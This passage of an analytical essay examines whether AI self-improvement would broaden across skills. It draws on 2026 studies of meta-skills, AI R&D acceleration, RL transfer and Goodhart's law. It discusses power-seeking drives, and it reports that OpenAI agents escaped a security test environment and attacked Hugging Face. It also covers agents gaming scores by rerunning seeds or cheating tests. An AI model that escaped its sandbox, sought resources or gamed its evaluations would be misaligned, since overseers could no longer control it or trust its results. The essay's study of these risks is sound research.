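Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes a related objection. In Bostrom's equation, a system's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. Benthall replies that recalcitrance depends on the task. He concentrates on prediction, where a system can gain only so much by rewriting itself. Once it makes nearly the best possible use of its data, it needs more data or hardware to improve further. For example, a weather forecaster at that point needs more weather stations. This is a good reason to doubt that prediction could be $G$, but it doesn't rule out programming, because a program can often get much better without new facts about the world.

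Thorstad is more sceptical of the idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A singularity hypothesis has to name a quantity and claim that its growth will accelerate and lead to a break in human history. Thorstad takes this quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents. He argues that supporters have given too little evidence for their assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the reasons for doubt.

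The comparison with Turing is weak evidence because it shows that a difference in design ability can have large effects once, in a field where nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. The proof assumes a proportionate gain at every step, including the late ones. Chalmers claims only that there is an initial case for this assumption. The proof survives Thorstad's objection because it shows what follows if the assumption is true. Whether it is true is partly an empirical question, and in 2010 nobody had a system on which to test it.

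### Improving at a task and improving the improver

As Liu and colleagues stressed, a better agent need not be a better improver, and only a better improver can feed back into the loop. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) separates the two in an experiment with skill packages, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent can open when it faces a certain kind of task. One package might explain how to export the parts of a 3D scene. The researchers also wrote a meta-skill, a package that explains how to improve other packages.

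An agent running on the model GPT-6 Luna follows the meta-skill. It reads the records of failed attempts at a task, works out what went wrong, and writes one or two revised packages. After testing these, it sends them to a separate reviewer that can't see its reasoning, and then chooses which version to continue from. It can try up to four revisions for each package. The agent then uses the same procedure on the meta-skill. To score a meta-skill $m$, Tao and colleagues have it guide the improvement of several task packages and average the gains:

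$$S(m; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left[ S(s_q^{\star}(m)) - S(s_q^{0}) \right]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of practice problems, $s_q^{0}$ is the package at the start of problem $q$, and $s_q^{\star}(m)$ is the package the agent ends up with when it follows $m$. In Chalmers's terms, task scores are a candidate for $H$, and a high-scoring meta-skill is closer to $G$.

Tao and colleagues tested the results on 83 tasks in eight fields. The figures are the percentage of attempts that passed:

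| Field (number of tasks) | No package | Human-written packages | Original meta-skill | Refined meta-skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (83) | 45.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 60.7 |
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0 | 40.0 | 68.0 | 92.0 |
| Media (9) | 55.6 | 68.9 | 62.2 | 84.4 |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0 | 47.1 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Finance (9) | 28.9 | 37.8 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| Office work (14) | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
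| Natural science (14) | 50.0 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4 | 68.6 | 54.3 | 51.4 |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6 | 41.8 | 52.7 | 47.3 |

With the original meta-skill, the agent improved its packages, which raised the pass rate by about 10 points. Refining the meta-skill added nearly 5 more. Tao and colleagues attribute the second gain to a stricter evidence rule that the agent wrote into its own procedure. The refined version accepts a fix only if a new attempt makes progress on the failure the fix was meant to address. It is no longer enough for the revised package to mention the failure.

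The improver got better, and the evidence for this is clearer than in AIDE², where the two improvers tied. But the gains were very uneven. Scores rose by 24 points in mathematics and 11 in software engineering, and fell slightly in science, cybersecurity and industrial systems. Some of these groups are tiny, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from Benthall's objection, with some tasks much easier than others for the same improver to improve.

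The comparison also doesn't demonstrate self-amplification, because it shows only that the refined meta-skill is better at improving task packages. To show that $G$ tracks $G'$, the refined meta-skill would also have to be better at producing the next meta-skill, by at least the same proportion, and this would have to continue for many rounds. The underlying model never changes, which Tao and colleagues say limits the gains to what a package can express. Their method also needs tasks that a program can score reliably. They kept the scoring out of the agent's reach so that it couldn't raise its score by changing the test.

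### The loop inside a company

At an AI company, the models themselves change, and the loop also includes people, hardware and money. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

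The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

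METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, although factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to say where it relied on redacted evidence, and it received no payment, only free use of the models.

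A company that doubles its rate of progress has sped up its research by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only the algorithms have sped up, the algorithms must be improving three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
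2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computers for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labor. Two to three times the progress therefore takes about four to nine times the labor.
3. Researchers make the easier discoveries first, and faster progress uses these up sooner. After several months, it may take about ten times the labor to keep going at the doubled rate.

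Cotra stresses how uncertain the tenfold figure is, but Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speedup. In her model, a tenfold increase in research labor doubles the rate of progress. If that doubling improves the next AI's research ability enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the research, progress keeps accelerating, and Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Otherwise, the rate levels off or falls back.

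METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers this one of METR's two central findings, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. One doubling could come from a self-amplifying process or from a single large gain due to a new tool. To tell them apart, METR would need to see whether the gains persist over several generations of models.

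The obstacle Chalmers considers most likely has so far had little visible effect. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. METR was partway through its assessment at the time.

### AI research is many skills

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) breaks research down into tasks, so it comes closer to testing Fodor's point about distinct abilities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

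The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both tasks are part of an AI company's technical work, but the agents did worse at the programming task, and programming is the ability Chalmers used as his example of $G$. If programming includes tasks with such different success rates, a single score for it may not show which part is holding back the rest. But success rates on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months, so a part that lags now may not lag for long.

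If AI speeds up only part of research, the rest can limit overall progress. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what the figure implies for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could at most double their output, including their output of code. An eightfold rise means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, or researchers may now write a lot of code that they once would have considered not worth the effort.

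If AI speeds up all the work, AI research as a whole might be self-amplifying even though no single part of it is. If it mostly produces extra code of little value, the next model will be only slightly better. OpenAI seems to allow for some of both. In an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration*, it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. As late as November, the company said that "humans are still central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

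### Why companies start with code

Companies have good reasons to aim at programming and AI research first, even if they mainly want something else. These skills seem the most likely to be self-amplifying, because AI systems consist largely of software and companies improve them through research. Code is also quick to check automatically, so an improvement loop can run many times without waiting for human review. By contrast, an AI that proposes treatments for a disease may have to wait years for a trial.

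Companies also have a commercial reason to improve coding agents. A company can use a better agent on its own code the day it is built, and sell it to other companies that write software. The revenue pays for research hardware.

In September, OpenAI said that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The benefits it hopes for mostly lie beyond AI research itself, such as cheaper AI for everyone, better defences against dangerous AI agents, and progress on alignment. Each of these is an $H$ in Chalmers's sense, and OpenAI expects to reach them through AI research. A company that cared only about curing diseases would have much the same reason to start with AI research, provided that skill at medical research rises along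 with skill at building AI.

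## Whether a narrow target gives a narrow explosion

Premise 3 is that the skill people choose predicts which other abilities grow. But a company that chooses programming might also get an AI that is better at hacking and negotiating, or it might choose programming in the hope of curing diseases and get an AI that is better only at programming. Chalmers defined what it means for one ability to track another, but only evidence from actual systems can show which abilities do.

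There are two separate reasons to expect a self-improving AI to gain more abilities than anyone asked for. First, a system that pursues goals has reason to become more capable in general, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Second, training on one skill can improve another, even in a system that has no goals.

### Why a chess robot might become a hacker

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because any sufficiently advanced AI will tend to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives, by which he means only that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot that only wants to play chess. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

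1. The robot chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Some of the available actions change its own software or hardware, or get it more time, energy and computers.
3. These actions help with almost any goal. A faster algorithm, for instance, improves every game from then on.
4. A sufficiently intelligent robot can work this out.
5. Nothing in its goal gives it a reason to hold back.
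6. So it improves itself and acquires resources.

The same argument would apply to a robot that proves theorems or makes paperclips. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalises it as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would help agents with a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

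If the thesis is right, a narrow goal doesn't keep a system's abilities narrow. To get more computers, the chess robot might learn to earn money, persuade people or, as Omohundro expects, break into other machines. Omohundro also doubts that people could prevent this by stopping the robot from editing its own code, since it could build another program to do the computations it can't do itself.

The argument requires a system that pursues a goal and can influence what it becomes. A model that a company retrains every few months has little such influence as long as people choose the training data, but an agent that writes the training data for its successor has much more.

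Even then, Bostrom lists several exceptions to step 3. Intelligence takes time and effort to acquire, so an agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need much of its own. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. He thinks an agent would value greater intelligence very highly if its goals are fairly open-ended and it could become the first superintelligence.

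The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might take over all the world's computers to do it. When mathematicians obtained an AI-assisted proof in November 2026, no such takeover happened. This fits Bostrom's exceptions, because a system that can finish its task with the resources it already has gains little from acquiring more.

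### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions step 5. He points out that Bostrom's thesis makes two claims, that certain things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve and that a wide range of agents would probably pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually have several goals. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

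Thorstad's main target is an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish it. But a much weaker claim is enough to cast doubt on premise 3. People with scruples still go to school, learn languages and earn money, all of which are useful for many purposes. A coding agent with the same scruples could still acquire abilities that its owners never chose, so Thorstad's objection bears more on how far such an agent would go to gain power than on whether it would acquire abilities beyond coding.

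In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives step 3 a mathematical form. He models an agent that maximises its expected utility, and represents ignorance of its goals by drawing its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Suppose one path leads to a single outcome, while another lets the agent choose later among nine others. Each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent will prefer the second path 90% of the time. An observer can therefore predict the agent's choice fairly confidently without knowing what it wants.

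But Tarsney also proves that this kind of reasoning can't rank every pair of options. For example, an agent might have to choose between acquiring more computers and learning chemistry. Each offers something the other doesn't, so which one makes the agent more powerful depends on its goals. Tarsney thinks the predictions are more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. For other agents, instrumental convergence is a reason to expect some extra abilities, but we often can't use it to predict which ones.

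Most of this debate is about imagined machines, but we have some recent evidence from real ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a security test escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a podcast interview that September, Cotra, who helped investigate, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it was a generic capability that might help the group. This is very close to step 3, and nobody had told them to do it. But their assigned task already involved breaking into computers, so the incident is better evidence that agents collect useful means than that they develop skills far from their task.

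### Goals that are easy to satisfy

If a system improves itself because its goal is difficult or endless, people could try giving it an easy one. A machine that only has to fetch a coffee needs to be about as capable as a waiter, and improving beyond that seems pointless. Under this proposal, people could decide how intelligent a system becomes by choosing how difficult its goal is.

The usual reply is that even an easy goal can fail to limit an agent's use of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. Each check is worth less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will continue as long as it has nothing better to do.

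Bostrom adds the condition that the agent must not have to give up anything relevant to get the extra resources. If an agent's utility is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, its expected utility is its chance of success. When that chance is 99.9%, greater ability can add at most 0.001. An agent that loses 0.002 of utility each time it improves itself will therefore stop, while one that loses nothing will continue.

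So the proposal can work if the goal penalizes effort. But somebody has to set the penalty, and it has to cover every way of gaining ability. If the agent is penalized for the electricity it uses, it has a reason not to build a larger computer, but it might still persuade somebody else to build one.

It also matters whether the goal is to perform an action or to bring about a result. An agent whose goal is to print the number 2 is finished once it does so. If its goal is for the user to know what 1 + 1 is, it could fail because the screen is broken or the user has left the room, and greater ability would help it deal with both problems. Companies mostly want results, such as software that works for its users.

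Another option is to build a satisficer, an agent that stops when its expected result is good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that an agent that can modify itself may not remain a satisficer. A maximiser with the same goal would always make the choice with the highest expected utility, so its expected results would be at least as good as the satisficer's. If finding a good plan is hard and editing its own code is easy, the easiest way for the satisficer to reach its threshold may be to turn itself into a maximiser.

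A commenter on the post gives an example. A satisficer that is content with an expected 9 paperclips goes on a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down, it gets 10. The satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5, below its threshold. A maximiser would turn down the 9 to get 10, so it expects an average of 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its threshold only by rewriting itself before the game begins.

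Other readers object that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. So the post's warning that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers seems too strong, though a satisficer struggling to reach its threshold could well be that dangerous. To avoid this danger, the later *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. Such an agent misses its goal if it overshoots, so producing more is not automatically better.

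All of these designs keep a system's abilities narrow by giving it a reason to stop improving, but people who want an intelligence explosion usually want the system to keep improving. A company that asks for the best possible programmer has set an open-ended goal. If it asked for an adequate programmer instead, it would get at most a short burst of improvement.

### What training on one skill does to others

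Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can often give the reward by checking an answer or running a test. Several groups have trained models on such tasks and then measured how the models' other skills changed. These measurements don't require assuming that the models pursue goals.

How far improvement spreads beyond the trained skill depends heavily on the skill. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and questions about tables. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on a different area. For logic, simulation and tables, most of the improvement came from training on the same kind of task. The paper attributes this difference to the models' initial training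 text, from which they had already learned a great deal about mathematics, code and science that reinforcement learning could bring out. Performance also improved more readily on easier problems than on hard ones.

Other experiments found less transfer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics mostly got better at other mathematics tests, while their programming and science scores hardly changed. The largest models, with 14 billion parameters, even got worse at a logic puzzle that requires combining a list of clues. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), however, two smaller models trained on mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores in programming and general reasoning.

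Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of models. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examines more than 20 publicly available models that are good at mathematics. It gives each a score that is positive if the model's gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks and negative if its performance on those tasks falls. Some scores were positive and others negative, so two companies could choose the same target and get opposite side effects.

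*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the findings only seem contradictory, and re-examines them across several kinds of task. Two models from different families practise on 48,000 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, and one of them also does a run with 5,000 coding problems added. For comparison, both models learn to imitate 40,000 worked solutions instead. This design can separate the effects of the model, the mix of problems and the training method. If all three matter, knowing that a model was trained on mathematics is not enough to predict what else will improve.

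These experiments used fairly small models, and none of them built a successor. The results might not apply to a company's largest models, which practise on many kinds of tasks at once. In the cross-domain study, training on an even mixture of all six areas improved general reasoning, with little interference between the areas. A company that trains on such a mixture would get broader ability, but partly because it had chosen a broader target.

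### A hacker that nobody trained

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access only to selected companies and organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skills arose from its training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, similarly said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the model's autonomy and reasoning gave it the skills of an advanced security researcher.

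This fits the cross-domain results, because a security flaw is usually a programming mistake. A model that can follow what a program does in unusual conditions can use that ability to repair the program or to break into it. Anthropic reports in the system card released with the announcement that Mythos Preview also made large gains over Claude Opus 4.6 on many other tests, so its progress in security was part of a general improvement.

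However, Anthropic's statement doesn't mean the model had never encountered security work. Public code and discussions about code include many security fixes, and ordinary practice at repairing software probably includes some too. Anthropic is also the only source for what it trained the model on.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes skeptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. If they are right, Mythos Preview was less of a leap than it seemed. But the similar scores also give some support to the idea that hacking skill comes with programming skill, since both companies concentrate on code. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also left security out of its training.

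This is a partial failure for premise 3. Anyone who knew a model was about to become much better at code could have predicted it would also become better at hacking. The size of that improvement was harder to predict, and it was large enough to change how Anthropic released the model. Training can also have side effects on how a model behaves, which is a separate problem from what it can do.

### Practice and where it comes from

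The opposite worry is that too little will spill over. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that companies could fully automate AI research and still not get a system that is superhuman at everything. He warns readers that he makes some of his claims flippantly, but the argument has a clear structure:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI systems don't either.
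2. Practice requires data about how the task actually goes, and AI companies lack this for most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulated practice doesn't replace the missing data.
5. The data will therefore appear only as people use AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

An AI that improved itself inside a sealed data centre would keep improving at its tests without becoming much more capable outside. Reed names this outcome after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

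Reed supports the first step by pointing to how uneven AI systems are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single weakness. If skills spread easily from one task to another, companies wouldn't need to pay for this.

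The second step depends on the difference between text about a task and a record of somebody doing it. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion. People have written plenty of strategy advice for it, so Claude can write convincing advice too, but he says Claude isn't much good at playing. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and opinions but very few records of the work itself. Code is an exception because programs are themselves text, so the internet contains the actual work. Reed guesses that without the internet, making AI good at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor, and he thinks most other skills are now in the position programming would have been in.

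### Three ways around the missing data

One reply is that AI systems learn very inefficiently. People become competent after far fewer examples, so automated researchers might invent methods that need much less data. Reed answers that even an enormous improvement is useless if the amount of relevant data is zero. A rough formula shows what this answer takes for granted:

$$\text{skill} \propto e\,(D + wD')$$

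Here $e$ is how much a system learns from each example, $D$ is the amount of data from the task itself, and $D'$ is the amount from other tasks. The weight $w$ is the fraction of what the system learns from other tasks that carries over to this one. If $D$ and $w$ are both zero, a hundredfold increase in $e$ changes nothing. But if $w$ is only 0.01, the same increase makes an example from another task as useful as an example from the task itself used to be.

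So Reed's argument works only if $w$ is close to zero, and the transfer experiments suggest that it varies. It seems to be fairly high between programming and security, and low between mathematics and some logic puzzles. Reed may well be right about tasks unlike anything in the training data, such as choosing which drone design would help an army most. His argument seems weaker for work that consists mostly of reading, calculating and writing.

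Another reply is that AI systems can generate their own practice. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes several ways to do this. A model can spend extra computing time searching for a better answer than it would normally give, and its successor can then learn to give that answer straight away. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, taught itself board games this way. Agents can also practise in simulated worlds, and developers can produce more of these by adding computers. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress but probably won't stop it.

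AlphaZero could practise against itself because the rules of a game determine who has won. Reed argues that simulations of most work have no such rules, so an automated researcher can't tell from a test of running companies alone whether a new method has made a model better at running one. He also suggests, more speculatively, that customers often reveal what they want only by choosing between actual products. On this view, which follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, the information doesn't exist until somebody offers the products for sale. Reed compares this with playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, but the other players make it irrelevant within about five minutes.

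Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. They note that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or even get worse. They also think we don't yet know how to evaluate systems that are better than people at everything, and warn that self-improvement could stall until we do. They add that a simulation can't settle a question about new physics or biology. Even if an AI thinks of a hypothesis in seconds, it still has to wait for the chemical reaction that tests it.

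Still, a simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Pilots who train in a simulator need some hours in a real aircraft, but fewer than they would without it. If simulated practice helps an AI in the same way, the need for real-world data would delay its progress in other fields but not determine how far it gets.

The remaining reply is continual learning, in which an AI might leave the data centre knowing little about, say, hospital management and then learn it within days on the job. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop such a fast learner in isolation, since they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method works best. But they could create a reasonable substitute from data they already have, by removing every trace of ten subjects from a model's training and then comparing how quickly different methods learn them. This would be a fair test of learning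 something unfamiliar, although it would cover only subjects that people had already written about.

Reed's sealed data centre is also unlike how AI companies work now, since they sell their models and more than a billion people use AI. Genewein and colleagues expect that improving the answers models give to so many users could produce a lot of good training data. This is consistent with Reed's view that superintelligence is possible and will come about through widespread use. But it shortens the delay he predicts, at least in fields where customers let AI companies learn from what they do.

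If Reed is right, AI companies and the holders of data both help decide what a self-improving AI gets better at. A hospital group can hold back progress in hospital management by keeping its records private, whatever target the AI company sets. Reed makes this point about data holders in general, and thinks they have more power than they realise.

### When one measure goes to infinity

Ord shows how an explosion in one ability could look complete while other abilities lag. His example starts with two measures of a system's reliability. If the system makes a mistake on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its tasks, its accuracy is $1 - \varepsilon$, and it completes an average of about $1/\varepsilon$ tasks for each mistake. Engineers express the second measure in units of time as the mean time between failures.

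| Accuracy | Tasks per mistake |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 100% | no limit |

If the system stops making mistakes on a certain date, the number in the right column goes to infinity on that date, while the number in the left column reaches 100%. A graph of the right column would look like an intelligence explosion, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics, because the infinity comes from the choice of scale.

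Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. An ability and its logarithm are similar, even though the logarithm grows far more slowly. Mean time between failures and accuracy are not similar, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

The same thing can happen between a narrow measure and a broad one. Suppose a test covers ten fields, and a system answers every programming question correctly but gets 40% in each of the other nine fields. Its mean time between failures in programming is infinite, but its overall score is 46%, and further improvement in programming can't raise it. This is worse than the slow tracking in Chalmers's analysis, where the second ability continued to grow.

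Ord applies this to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. Even an infinite time horizon would only mean that the model does the kinds of computer work in METR's test with perfect reliability. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Ord also suspects that performance may level off in fields without a verifiable reward, even for a system with unlimited computing power. Reed predicts something similar.

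### What grew and what lagged in 2026

If Reed and Ord are right, progress should be fastest where a computer can check the answer, and mathematics fits that description very well. Genewein and colleagues list some of the results from 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the advantages of quantum computers. OpenAI also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Many of the new proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

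Mathematics has two things that Reed says most fields lack. A written proof is the work itself, just as a program is, and a proof checker can judge as many attempts as a company can afford. So we can learn little from these results about whether AI could become as good at running a company. But they are evidence against the idea that practice on checkable problems only teaches a model to repeat what it has seen, since nobody had solved these problems before.

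Vision is one of the skills that have lagged. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, tests models on questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Training on mathematics and code develops reasoning most directly, so a model can apparently get much better at reasoning without getting much better at seeing. But the lag is small in absolute terms, since the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

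Forecasting is harder for Reed to explain. It can take months to find out whether a prediction was right, and no program can check it any sooner. Yet the forecasting platform Metaculus found that a team of the best bots had almost caught up with a team of professionals. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points about a year earlier (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

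Reed could reply that forecasting has plenty of practice data, because models can train on old questions with known answers. Each outcome is also clear once it arrives, unlike the quality of a management decision. But even if that's right, a skill with slow feedback can improve quickly if enough feedback has already accumulated. Medicine has a lot of it in old trials and patient records, while a company entering a completely new market has almost none.

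## What happens to the features the measure leaves out

Skills improve fastest when they are easy to score, and a self-improving system gets better at whatever raises the score. Premise 4 is that this score, the measure, captures what people want. But a measure rarely covers everything people care about, so they can't tell from a rising score what is happening to the rest.

### Goodhart's law

Reed named his argument after Goodhart's law, which describes this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

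In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. The same thing happens when a loop keeps the highest-scoring of many agents. If 100 versions are equally good and luck typically moves each score by 3 points, the top one will score about 7.5 points above average despite being no better than the others. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can exploit this by rerunning an experiment with different random seeds until one run scores well.

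In the extremal variant, the measure works in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. *Janus* (2026) shows this with a fluorescent protein. A model learned to predict brightness from variants close to the natural protein, and its predictions then guided a search for brighter variants. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

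The causal variant occurs when people change the measure and the goal doesn't change with it. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, if long answers tend to be better because informative answers need more words, a model that learns to write longer answers won't necessarily write more informative ones.

In the adversarial variant, someone else has a reason to distort the measure. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect the reward. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated its models as too weak for such strategies and warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

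The damage a flawed measure does depends on how large its errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the problem is mild, and high scorers are just less good than they look. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than hugely good results, and among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse result. Successful cheating produces this kind of error, because a program that passes every test without doing its job has about the largest error possible.

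### A measure that counts two features out of three

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete measure must eventually do harm. In the paper's model, people care about $L$ features of the world and always prefer more of each. The features share limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. Each feature $i$ has a minimum value, $b_i$. The measure includes only some of the features, and the AI increases the measure as far as it can.

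Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state $s^*$, then

$$s_k^* = b_k \quad \text{for every feature } k \text{ that the measure leaves out}$$

Once the process settles, every feature outside the measure is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could raise the score by taking a little from it and giving it to a feature inside the measure, so the process wouldn't have settled.

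Suppose the owners of a coding agent want its software to be correct, fast and easy to maintain. The agent has 3 units of effort to divide among these features and starts with 0.9 on each, leaving 0.3 unused. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit on a feature adds less than the one before. The measure counts only correctness and speed.

| Stage | Correctness and speed (each) | Maintainability | Measured score | True value |
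|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 2.85 |
| Spare effort used up | 1.05 | 0.90 | 2.05 | 3.00 |
| Maintainability falling | 1.25 | 0.50 | 2.24 | 2.94 |
| True value back at its starting level | 1.375 | 0.25 | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Maintainability gone | 1.50 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

At first the agent puts its spare effort into correctness and speed, and the owners are better off. Once that runs out, it can raise its score only by taking effort away from maintainability. The score keeps rising, but the true value falls well below where it started.

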